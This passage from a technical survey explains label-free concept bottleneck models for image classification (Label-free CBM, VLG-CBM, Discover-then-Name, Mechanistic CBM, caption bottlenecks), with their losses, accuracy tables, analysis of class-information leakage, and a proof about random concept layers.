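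The last two filters check concepts against CLIP's scores, not against the images. CIFAR-10 has many images of horses, deer and dogs, yet "legs" failed the test for presence, probably because CLIP responds weakly to such small, blurry photographs. The final filter keeps a concept when the concept layer agrees with CLIP, so if CLIP gives high scores to the wrong images and the layer copies the mistake, the concept will still pass.

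The filters make little difference to accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.3% with all five filters and 86.6% with none. But the filters change the explanations. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With them, the concepts with the largest weights included four wheels and a steering wheel.

GPT-3 was essential only for CUB, the bird dataset. When the researchers took the initial concepts from ConceptNet instead, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on four other datasets but dropped from 74.3% to 2.2% on CUB, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on species like the groove-billed ani. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses similar prompts and filters, now with GPT-3.5, and on CIFAR-100 it gets about 26 concepts per class before filtering and 17 after.

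### Learning to match CLIP's scores

CLIP next scores every training image for every remaining concept. For concept i, this gives a list P_i with one score per image. The concept layer, which is a single matrix of weights applied to the backbone features, gives its own list q_i for the same images. Training makes the two lists as similar as possible. Both lists are first standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, written q̄_i and P̄_i. Every entry is then cubed, and the similarity is the cosine between the results:

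sim(q_i, P_i) = (q̄_i³ · P̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖P̄_i³‖)

The loss is minus the sum of these similarities over all concepts. Training stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall.

Cubing gives images with extreme scores much more weight. If the two lists agree exactly, an image one standard deviation above the mean adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the dot product with or without cubing. An image three standard deviations above adds 3 × 3 = 9 without cubing and 27 × 27 = 729 with it. This suits a concept like "webbed feet", which few images show, because most of the variation in the list is then small differences between images without webbed feet, and there is little reason to copy those.

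Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answers are known because each unit stands for one class. They used the measure to pick the class name that best described each unit. Averaged over four sets of images, the cubed version was right for 63% of the units, compared with 10% for an ordinary cosine. A third measure reached 77%, but it can't be used to train a concept layer by gradient descent. The test supports cubing as a way to match units with words, but it doesn't compare concept layers trained with and without cubing.

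Because the scores are standardised, a score of zero means that the image is average for that concept, not that the concept is absent. The explanations nevertheless mark negative scores with "NOT", as when the model recognised a red-headed woodpecker partly by the absence of "a rosy breast". All birds have feathers, but unless every photograph gets the same score for feathers, some would score below average and be marked "NOT feathers".

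### Fitting a sparse label predictor

With the concept layer frozen, the last step is to fit the weights W and constants b of a linear label predictor. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted each class to depend on few concepts, so they added a penalty known as the elastic net. With c_n for the standardised concept scores of image n, y_n for its class and CE for the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), the fit minimises

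Σ_n CE(W c_n + b, y_n) + λ [ (1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights) ]

The two parts of the penalty act differently on small weights. Halving a weight of 0.01 barely lowers the squared part, so that part shrinks weights without removing them. The absolute part grows at the same rate at any weight size, so a weight goes to exactly zero if it doesn't reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely absolute.

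λ sets how many weights are non-zero, but nobody knows in advance which λ gives the desired count. A solver called GLM-SAGA therefore fits a series of models, starting with a λ so large that very few weights are non-zero and lowering it in steps. Srivastava and colleagues later used 50 values, from the largest λ down to one five-hundredth of it, each about 12% smaller than the one before. They took the model closest to their target count and deleted its smallest weights until it matched.

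Label-free CBM has a target of 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Its ImageNet model has 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million possible ones, which is still more than most people would read. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a Label-free bird model, 49% of its predictions changed, so a display of the top five concepts leaves out evidence that often determines the prediction.

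### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The table gives the results for five datasets, including Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. "Sparse" means 25 to 35 weights per class, and "dense" means the number of weights is not limited. The rows without concepts are linear probes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 128 | 824 | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |
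| No concepts, dense | 88.80% | 70.10% | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| No concepts, sparse | 82.96% | 58.34% | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Label-free CBM, dense | 87.50% | 67.93% | 74.25% | 48.25% | 74.09% |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, the standard Label-free model is 4.2 points behind the unrestricted network. The dense version is two points behind, so about half of the gap comes from the concept layer and the rest from sparsity.

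Under the same limit on weights, the concepts beat the raw backbone features on both CIFAR datasets and Places365, but lose on the birds and ImageNet. The backbones may explain this pattern. For the birds and ImageNet, the backbone had already learned the classes the model had to predict, so a few of its features provide much of the information needed to identify each class. For the other three datasets, the backbone had learned something else, and concepts written with the classes in mind summarized its features more efficiently.

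Models with similar accuracy can explain their predictions differently. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy was 71.89%, almost the same as before. But the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could differ considerably, even though both versions looked relevant. Each explanation describes, at most, how one particular model reached its answer, and other features could also distinguish the classes.

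The researchers recommend the method for subjects that CLIP knows well. For small medical datasets with expert labels, they think it's better to use those labels.

### VLG-CBM: boxes instead of similarity scores

CLIP gives every image a score for every phrase, even phrases that make no sense for a picture. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music", for example, among the concepts of a Label-free model. Their method, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector. It takes an image and some phrases and returns boxes around the parts of the image that match, each with a confidence value, and it can return no box if it finds no match.

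The concepts come from a language model with Label-free CBM's prompts. From there, the method has five steps.

1. For each training image, the detector searches for the concepts on the list for that image's class.
2. The method drops every box with a confidence of 0.15 or less.
3. A concept gets the label "yes" for an image if at least one of its boxes remains, and "no" otherwise. Concepts with no box in any image leave the list.
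4. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone features, with a separate yes-or-no loss for each concept. Some training images are cropped to a single box and labelled with that box's concept alone.
5. A sparse label predictor follows, fitted in the same way as before.

The threshold has little effect on accuracy, with 0.10 and 0.20 giving results within a point of each other on the birds and on Places365. Cropping a fifth of the time raised bird accuracy by only 0.1 points, and cropping every time lowered it by more than three points.

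VLG-CBM's label predictor can be much sparser than Label-free CBM's. Srivastava and colleagues call the average number of non-zero weights per class the number of effective concepts (NEC). At an NEC of five, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on the birds and 73.2% on ImageNet, while Label-free CBM reached 53.5% and 60.3%.

VLG-CBM's explanations also rely far less on absent concepts. On the bird images, these made up 23% of the top five reasons in Label-free CBM and 0.6% in VLG-CBM. Yes-or-no labels probably explain some of the difference. If 5% of images have a concept, standardising turns a perfect "yes" into 4.4 and a perfect "no" into −0.2, so an absent concept adds little to any class total.

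### What the labels can reveal about the class

The first step of VLG-CBM uses each image's correct class. The detector searches a photograph of a robin only for the concepts on the robin's list, and VLG-CBM marks every other concept in the dataset "no" for that photograph without a search. This saves a great deal of computing and prevents some false detections. It also means that a "yes" carries information about the class.

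Let S_y be the list for class y. The label for concept j is "yes" only if j is on S_y and the detector also finds j in the image. The best a concept layer can do with features z is to predict the probability of that combination:

p_j(z) = P(j is on S_y and the detector finds j | z)

If the detector finds concept j in nearly every image it searches, the second condition has almost no effect. The layer then only has to estimate the probability that the image belongs to a class with j on its list, which it can do without detecting j at all. If only one of 200 species has j on its list, a "yes" identifies the species, and if 20 species share it, a "yes" narrows the choice from 200 to 20.

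Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of robins and 100 of bullfinches, and the language model listed "red breast" for the robin but not for the bullfinch. A red breast is visible in 90 photographs of each species, and the detector makes no mistakes. The labels are then "yes" for 90 robins and no bullfinches. A layer that correctly detects red breasts matches all 100 robin labels but only ten of the bullfinch labels, or 55% overall. A layer that outputs "yes" for every robin and "no" for every bullfinch matches 95%, so training would favour the layer that recognises robins.

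On the CUB bird dataset, about 28% of the detector's "yes" labels disagreed with human annotation, but such errors can average out in training if they are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the harmful errors are those that correlate with the backbone features. The 90 missing labels for bullfinches are of this kind, because the features encode the species.

How much this happens in practice depends on how many classes share each concept and how selective the detector is. The labels preserve some differences within a class, since a robin facing away from the camera should get a "no" for its breast. CUB's majority-vote labels don't preserve these differences. Cropping to a single box should also help, because a picture of a beak alone contains fewer clues to the species.

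The published evidence for VLG-CBM doesn't settle whether its units detect concepts or recognise classes. Srivastava and colleagues show that the images with the highest score for a concept do contain it, but the top images for "red breast" would also contain one if the unit had learned to recognise robins. High accuracy with five concepts per class could come from accurate detection, or from concept scores that each stand for a small group of classes. A direct test would be to search every image for every concept, retrain the model on the resulting labels and compare it with the original.

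Other ways of producing labels can avoid this problem or make it worse. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model labels about 1,000 images for each concept, and the sample is balanced across classes to avoid tying concepts to particular ones. A baseline in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a prompt that states the image's class before asking whether a concept is present. LLaVA could therefore base its answer on the class instead of the image.

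### One photograph in both pipelines

For example, a training photograph might show a robin from behind, with its grey back and dark tail visible but its red breast hidden. The robin's list includes "red breast" and "grey back", while "dark tail" is only on the blackbird's. The numbers below are invented.

| Concept | Visible? | CLIP score, standardised | CLIP score, cubed | Detector's confidence | VLG-CBM label |
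|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | no | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.08 | no |
| Grey back | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | yes |
| Dark tail | yes | 0.3 | 0.03 | no search | no |

Label-free CBM gives "red breast" the strongest target for this photograph of a robin, although it is the only one of the concepts that isn't visible. CLIP recognises the robin, and captions about robins often mention red breasts. Label-free CBM then cubes the targets, so the photograph strongly influences what the layer learns about "red breast" and has almost no influence on what it learns about "dark tail", which is visible.

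VLG-CBM labels the breast correctly because the detector finds only a weak match, and the threshold removes its box. It also labels the back correctly, and some rounds of training will use an image cropped to the back. It wrongly labels the tail "no" because the detector never searched for it.

Once trained, both models classify a new photograph using only its backbone features, without CLIP scores, detector boxes or a class name. But if the concept layer has learned to recognise robins, it will still give this bird a high score for "red breast".

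### Concept maps and class hierarchies

Several later models keep the surrogate labels and the sparse label predictor but change what lies between them. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) extended Label-free CBM to locate each concept in the image. Their model, SALF-CBM, relies on CLIP's tendency to respond more to what is inside a red circle drawn on an image. They made 49 copies of each training image, each with a circle at a different point of a 7 × 7 grid, and scored every copy. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, that comes to about 59 million copies.

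The concept layer then learns a 7 × 7 map for each concept, and training applies the cubed cosine separately at each grid point. Averaging the map gives a single score for the label predictor. With a sparse label predictor, ImageNet accuracy was 75.32%, compared with 71.95% for Label-free CBM and 74.35% for a sparse classifier without concepts. Other grids and circle sizes gave between 74.2% and 75.3%. CLIP's input still includes the picture outside the circle, so the score at a grid point can include evidence from elsewhere.

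In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) explained predictions at two levels of detail. They trained two concept layers on the same backbone, one for broad categories such as "dog" and one for specific classes such as "Tibetan mastiff". GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's thousand classes into 61 categories and wrote concepts for those categories, while the specific classes kept Label-free CBM's concepts. Both layers learned from CLIP with the cubed cosine, and an extra loss encouraged them to rely on the same regions of the image.

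Each layer has its own sparse label predictor. The researchers fitted the two predictors separately, then trained them together with a loss that penalises contradictions, such as "golden retriever" paired with "cat". On ImageNet, this reduced the share of images whose specific answer fell outside the predicted category from 19.3% to 15.6%.

The hierarchical model scored 75.54% on ImageNet. To check whether the extra concepts explained the gain, Xie and colleagues gave Label-free CBM the same total number, and its accuracy rose only from 71.95% to 72.09%. They credit the hierarchy, but their other results suggest that the gain may come mainly from the training. Without joint training and the two added losses, the hierarchical model scored 72.03%, hardly better than Label-free CBM. Joint training with the contradiction loss raised its accuracy to 74.90%, which is most of the gain.

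That stage also retrains the remaining weights without the sparsity penalty. The penalty shrinks useful weights as well as useless ones, so retraining could raise accuracy even without a hierarchy. Giving Label-free CBM the same extra training would separate the effect of retraining from that of the hierarchy.

*TraCE* (2026) applies the same recipe to video. It trains its object and scene concepts with the cubed cosine and puts a sparse classifier on top. These concepts come from a language model that is given the training videos rather than only the class names. This should produce fewer concepts that are typical of an action but never appear on screen.

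### Adding a few human labels

A small number of human labels can correct the annotating model's errors. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, build on the idea that CLIP's vectors may be more useful than its scores. CLIP may score "red breast" inaccurately on individual images and still give similar-looking birds similar vectors. If a person labels some of the images, those labels can be extended to images with nearby vectors.

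The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that predicts a value at a new point from known values nearby and also estimates its own uncertainty. The influence of a labelled image with vector z_a on a new image with vector z_b is proportional to

exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²)

where the training data determine the distance ρ. At a distance of ρ the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at three times that distance it is about 1%. The researchers began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, the model's uncertainty determined which concepts to ask about. The predicted concept scores feed a linear label predictor. Unlike Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, this model still needs the vision-language model when it classifies a new image.

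Debole and colleagues compared the concept scores with human labels using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". On CUB, their model scored 0.82 with CLIP's vectors, compared with 0.79 for VLG-CBM and 0.48 for Label-free CBM. With vectors from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, it scored 0.89. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on all the human labels scored 0.86, so part of the advantage must come from the better image features.

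The bird result may also overstate the method's performance, because a model can score well on CUB's majority-vote labels merely by grouping photographs by species. Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn objects, is a harder test in this respect because the task is only to pick out one kind of red object, and the class gives little information about most of the concepts. On Shapes3d, the model scored 0.91 with CLIP's vectors, while Label-free CBM scored 0.57 and VLG-CBM 0.54. Human labels for 0.7% of the training images accounted for most of that difference.

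Yan and colleagues use no machine-made concept labels. In one version of their model, people label the concepts and outline the matching regions in 5% of the training images, and the rest have only class labels. Its class accuracy was within 1.6 points of the version with every image annotated. The outlines make it possible to train a concept score to depend on the right part of the image, which can't be done with a CLIP score or a yes-or-no label.

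## Concepts found inside the network or written out for each image

LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all begin with a list that a language model writes from the class names, without seeing an image. Some entries name things that aren't visible in the images. In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025), GPT-3.5's answers about the palm warbler included "feeds on the ground". For a set of skin lesion photographs, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which appears in none of the images. Other entries name visible things that the backbone's features don't encode or that don't help to tell the classes apart. Filters like those in Label-free CBM can remove bad phrases but can't add useful ones that the language model left out.

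Some methods find the concepts that a backbone already encodes and then name them. Others have a model retrieve or write phrases for each image instead of using a fixed list of concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders and Discover-then-Name

A single backbone feature rarely corresponds to a single concept. The same number might rise for stripes, fences and fog. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the features as a combination of a few directions from a large stock, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing. For an image with features z, it computes

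h = ReLU(W_E (z − b) + b_E),  ẑ = W_D h + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of h is a unit, and each column of W_D is that unit's direction in the feature space. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j h_j

averaged over the images. The first term makes the rebuilt features ẑ resemble the originals. The second charges for every active unit, so a unit stays at zero unless it improves the copy by more than it costs. If an image's features lie close to 0.8 times one direction plus 0.3 times another, the cheapest good answer is to activate those two units and no others. Neither term involves words, so a direction need not match anything that people have a name for.

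Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained such a network on CLIP's features for CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They named each unit with the word whose CLIP text vector was closest to the unit's direction, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. This needs no language model. The same named units serve every dataset, so a new task needs only a new label predictor. The table gives the accuracy with ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP.

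| | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | not tested | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

The concepts lower accuracy by at most one percentage point here. A small loss is expected, because the model has thousands of units designed to reproduce the backbone features. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* limited the same design to about five concepts per class decision, ImageNet accuracy was 60.2%.

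The naming step always returns a word, however poor the match. Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridge". After they added longer phrases to the vocabulary, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the units became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a prominent arch bridge, and Lisbon has a prominent suspension bridge. The units had not changed, but a reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would get the wrong idea of what the unit detects.

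In a user study, people rated the names as generally accurate. Some units had a clear theme but the wrong name, and units whose direction lay far from every word often had no clear theme. Rao and colleagues also compared the units with human attribute labels for photographs of scenes. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The named units scored 18.3 out of 100, and a direct CLIP search for each attribute scored 22.0.

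### A few concepts for each image

Naming a direction by its nearest word works only if the backbone shares a space with text, as CLIP's does. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, wanted to use any backbone, and showed their concepts as pictures. They stacked the features of many images into a matrix A, with one row per image, and looked for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product comes close to it:

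minimise ‖A − UC‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector, and the entries of U are the amounts of each concept in each image. A new image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept vector. The researchers show people a concept by displaying the image crops that match it best.

Cosines are almost never exactly zero, so every concept would have some influence on the prediction for every image. Schrodi and colleagues therefore subtract a learned offset from each score, keep the k highest results and set the rest to zero before passing them to the label predictor. On ImageNet, k was 42 out of 3,000 concepts. The concepts kept vary from image to image, and the prediction is still a weighted sum of the remaining scores.

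They counted a concept as active if its score was not zero and it had a non-zero weight for at least one class. On average, an ImageNet prediction involved 42 active concepts in their model, 4,238 in Label-free CBM and 3,019 in VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's count is high even though each class has only five weights, because the thousand classes have different sets of five and the winning class has to outscore all the others. The count is somewhat harsh on VLG-CBM, because someone who wants to know why the model chose "robin" over "bullfinch" needs only the ten or so concepts with a weight for either class.

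Keeping so few concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. The model scored 79.3% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% without the selection step, 78.8% for VLG-CBM and 80.9% for the original network. On the CUB bird dataset and Places365, it scored about half a percentage point lower than VLG-CBM.

Showing a concept as pictures avoids giving it a wrong name, but viewers then have to name it themselves. Crops of a tiger's flank could stand for stripes, orange or fur, and two people may read them differently. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts in words. The descriptions were good overall but often poor for concepts that were abstract or not centred on an object, so the researchers corrected some by hand.

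### Mechanistic CBM

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* combines concept discovery with names and labels. Its method, Mechanistic CBM, starts from a classifier already trained for the task. The researchers tested it on CUB, ImageNet and ISIC 2018, a set of skin lesion images with seven diagnoses.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's features. For ImageNet it has four times as many units as there are features. The researchers went no higher because they would have to pay to label every surviving concept. They then remove units that never or hardly ever activate, as long as this barely changes the recovered loss

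R = 1 − (L(ẑ) − L(z)) / (L(0) − L(z))

where L is the original classifier's error when it receives the given features. R is 100% if the rebuilt features work as well as the real ones, and 0% if they work no better than a vector of zeros. After this pruning, R was 97.6% on ImageNet, 99.4% on the lesions and 89.4% on the birds, so the bird concepts miss more of what the classifier used.

GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, then names each unit. It receives ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are random, and half are chosen to look as similar as possible to the first group, so that the name describes what sets the two groups apart. The prompt forbids class names. Merging near-identical names left 278 concepts for the birds, 73 for the lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. The highlighting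 sometimes led to wrong names. For example, some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighted region was the skin around the mole.

At this point Discover-then-Name would use the units directly. Mechanistic CBM discards them, because the researchers regard each name as only a hypothesis about what its unit does. A backbone trained to classify birds may well have a direction for robins, and a language model that can't write "robin" has to call it something, perhaps "red breast". So GPT-4.1 next labels about 1,000 images for each concept, up to 500 that strongly activate the unit and an equal number that don't. It sees 25 at a time in a grid, beside a second grid of the unit's strongest images for reference. A new concept layer learns from these labels by minimising

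(1 / |Ω|) Σ_{(i,k) ∈ Ω} BCE(ĉ_k(x_i), c_k(x_i))

Ω is the set of image-concept pairs that have a label, ĉ is the predicted probability, c is GPT-4.1's answer, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. Pairs without a label are left out of the loss. The concept layer is followed by a sparse label predictor, fitted with the same solver as in Label-free CBM.

If the unit called "red breast" really detects robins, GPT-4.1 can now label a bullfinch "yes" even though its image doesn't activate the unit, which helps train the new layer to detect the breast. The repair depends on the accuracy of GPT-4.1's labels. The researchers compared these with crowdworkers' labels for 293 CUB attributes, using 25 random images for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with the crowdworkers 65.9% of the time when it had only the attribute's name, and 69.5% with the reference grid. Showing one image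 at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

Noise in the crowdworkers' labels limits how high agreement can go. But around nine in ten of the labels are "no", so if the images were a simple random sample, answering "no" every time would have given higher agreement than any of the three figures. In that case, GPT-4.1 must often have reported attributes that the crowdworkers did not.

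### Accuracy with the same number of concepts

A limit on non-zero weights per class (NEC) caps how many concepts a model can use. With three classes and an NEC of five, at most 15 concepts can have non-zero weights. This is restrictive for a varied class such as pineapples, which may appear peeled or growing in a field. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* instead uses the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, the method multiplies every concept score by its weight, takes the absolute values, and counts how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of their total. NCC is the average of these counts.

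In the earlier example, the contributions to "robin" were 1.8 from red breast, −0.1 from webbed feet and 0.25 from long tail. Their absolute values add up to 2.15, and 95% of that is 2.04. Red breast and long tail together give 2.05, so the count is two, although all three weights are non-zero.

The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5 and average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. Discover-then-Name runs on CLIP's ViT-B/16. The other models have an advantage because they use a network already trained on the task.

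| | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | Lesions, NCC 5 | Lesions, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | not run | not run |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
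| Original network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

For the VLG-CBM in this table, the detector searched every image for every concept, so the labels no longer depend on the class. The researchers skipped ImageNet because the search would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor. On the birds, this version scores 69.1%, while Srivastava and colleagues reported 75.8% for the original at an NEC of five. Limiting NCC to five is, if anything, less strict than limiting NEC to five, because reaching 95% of a total never takes more concepts than there are non-zero weights. Some of the original's accuracy therefore probably came from class information in its labels, though more false detections in the wider search could also explain part of the drop.

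Mechanistic CBM leads at every level. At an NCC of five, it beats VLG-CBM by 4.6 points on the birds and 8.2 on the lesions. This doesn't prove that discovered concepts are better, because the two methods also use different models to label their concepts. GPT-4.1 may be a better annotator than Grounding DINO, particularly for medical images. Using GPT-4.1 to label a list of concepts written in advance would separate the two explanations.

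The researchers also checked how well each concept layer predicts its own annotator's labels on test images. On the bird images, the average AUROC was 0.90 for Mechanistic CBM and 0.62 for VLG-CBM. For the worst tenth of VLG-CBM's concepts, it was 0.46, slightly below chance. These low scores support the complaint that some concepts on a prewritten list can't be learned from the data, or at least not from a detector's labels. The test doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Mechanistic CBM's score may also be higher because its method of choosing images to label leaves out many borderline cases.

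### Retrieving phrases for each image

*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* does without a list for the task and without any training. Its concept bank contains about five million noun phrases from four collections of image captions. For each new image, CLIP retrieves the 2,048 phrases that match best. The method then looks for a small set of them that together reproduce the image's vector. With z for that vector, t_i for the text vector of phrase i and w_i for its weight, it minimises

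‖z − Σ_i w_i t_i‖² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

The penalty on absolute values sets many weights to zero, as in a sparse label predictor. It also discourages the method from using several phrases with the same meaning. The method predicts the class whose name has the text vector closest to the rebuilt vector Σ w_i t_i.

For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the phrases with the largest weights included "beige blanket coat", "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and, with a negative weight, "maltese dog terrier". The prediction was correct. The weights say how to rebuild the image's vector, though, which is a different matter from how to choose a class. If t_y is the text vector for the name of class y, the score for y is proportional to

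Σ_i w_i (t_i · t_y)

so a phrase counts towards a class only as far as CLIP's text network places it near the class name. "White wheaten dog" can contribute a lot because it is nearly the name of a breed.

Over 12 datasets, the method averaged 54.3% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for ordinary CLIP classification with class names. The method tries to copy CLIP's vector, so one would hope for a result close to CLIP's. Accuracy on ImageNet rose with the size of the bank, from 59.2% with about 4,000 phrases from GPT-3 to 61.5% with 45,000 caption phrases and 62.7% with all five million. With a trained linear classifier at the end, the average over the 12 datasets was 78.3%, less than a point below the linear probe and 3.4 points above Label-free CBM.

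The researchers also used the 312 CUB attributes as the bank, to see whether the method could find the ones people had marked. Its concept accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels.

A large bank probably contains a phrase for almost anything in a photograph. But CLIP still ranks the phrases by how well they fit the whole image, so it may choose phrases about red breasts for a photograph of a robin seen from behind.

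### Writing a description for each image

A vision-language model that generates text can describe an image without a concept bank. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces LangCBM, in which such a model describes the visual concepts in text, and a light extraction step and a classifier then turn that text into a class. The researchers fine-tune the vision-language model on example outputs and can add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They report that its concept and class accuracy is competitive with other designs on synthetic and real images, and that its accuracy after human corrections is high. If the reward depends on getting the class right, this training could shift the descriptions towards whatever identifies the class, as joint training can with numerical scores.

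*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vision-language model frozen. For most datasets, a small version of Qwen3-VL writes five captions per image, following a checklist of attributes such as colour, texture and the shape of parts. A script then replaces the names of classes and broader categories with a neutral phrase like "the object". A second network, RoBERTa, reads each caption and gives every class a total score, which the model averages over the captions.

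The model scored 76.9% on the CUB birds, 73.9% on ImageNet, 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on food. It scored 84.2% on flowers, well below the 96.6% listed for LaBo in the same comparison. The captions may leave out small differences between petals that CLIP's features retain.

RoBERTa is not a linear label predictor, so we can't directly read off how much each phrase contributed to a class's total. Cagliyan and colleagues estimate the contribution by erasing the phrase and measuring how far the total falls. This estimate depends on the rest of the caption. If a caption mentions the red breast twice, erasing one mention may change nothing, even though the red breast determined the prediction.

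Two related designs give the final step information beyond the description. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, explanation bottleneck models generate text for each image but also pass the image features to the classifier, which creates a side channel. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the label predictor with a frozen language model that reasons over the concepts in words. On datasets without concept labels, it chooses among the ten highest-ranked classes from an earlier prediction, so its answer depends partly on a guess made before the language model reads anything.

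A guess can also enter through the captions. Cagliyan and colleagues call their design free of leakage by construction, because the classifier sees only text and can't influence the frozen model that writes it. This stops image information from reaching the classifier except through the text, but the captioning model could still recognise the bird first and then describe a typical member of the species. Given the picture of the robin from behind, it might write "small bird with a red breast and grey back". The script would find no class name to remove, RoBERTa would correctly answer "robin", and the explanation would include a red breast that isn't visible in the picture.

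Their check on the phrases wouldn't catch invented details. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase goes with its class, and it approved 92% of the bird phrases. A red breast invented for a photo of a robin would pass, because robins do have red breasts. Finding such errors requires comparing the captions with the images.

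## What the mathematics says about linear concept layers

In LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear, and two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. With W_c for the weights of the concept layer, and W_F and b for the weights and constants of the label predictor, the class totals are

W_F c + b = W_F (W_c z) + b = (W_F W_c) z + b

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix that maps backbone features directly to classes, like a linear probe. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM standardise the concept scores between the two layers, but this only shifts and rescales them, so the layers still combine into one linear map.

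Suppose a backbone has two features, z₁ and z₂, and a linear probe has learned that the total for robin should be z₁ + 2z₂. Now pick two "concepts" arbitrarily, with scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A label predictor with weights 1.5 and −0.5 gives

1.5(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5(z₁ − z₂) = z₁ + 2z₂

so the bottleneck model gives every image the same robin total as the probe, whether we name the first concept "red breast" or "taken on a Tuesday".

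Any other pair of concepts would work too, unless one score is a multiple of the other, since the second score then adds no information. With d features, d concepts are enough to reproduce every linear probe, as long as no concept is a weighted sum of the others.

### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava and colleagues worked out what happens with fewer than d concepts. They fill W_c with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, so the k concepts are directions that nobody has trained or named. Let f(z) = w · z + b be any linear function of the features, such as a probe's total for one class. For each random W_c, take the linear function of the concept scores that comes closest to f. Its squared error, averaged over images and over random draws of W_c, satisfies

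E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The proof has three steps.

1. The label predictor's constant can cancel the average error, which leaves only the variance of the error. Weights v on the concept scores amount to weights W_cᵀv on the features, so this variance is at most λ_max ‖w − W_cᵀv‖².
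2. As v varies, W_cᵀv covers every combination of the k random directions, which together form a flat k-dimensional subspace. The best v gives the point in that subspace closest to w. What remains is the part of w at right angles to the subspace.
3. The normal distribution favours no direction, so the subspace is equally likely to point any way. If we rotate the axes so that the subspace lies along the first k of them, each of the d coordinates of w contributes ‖w‖²/d to the squared length on average. The d − k coordinates outside the subspace therefore contribute (1 − k/d)‖w‖².

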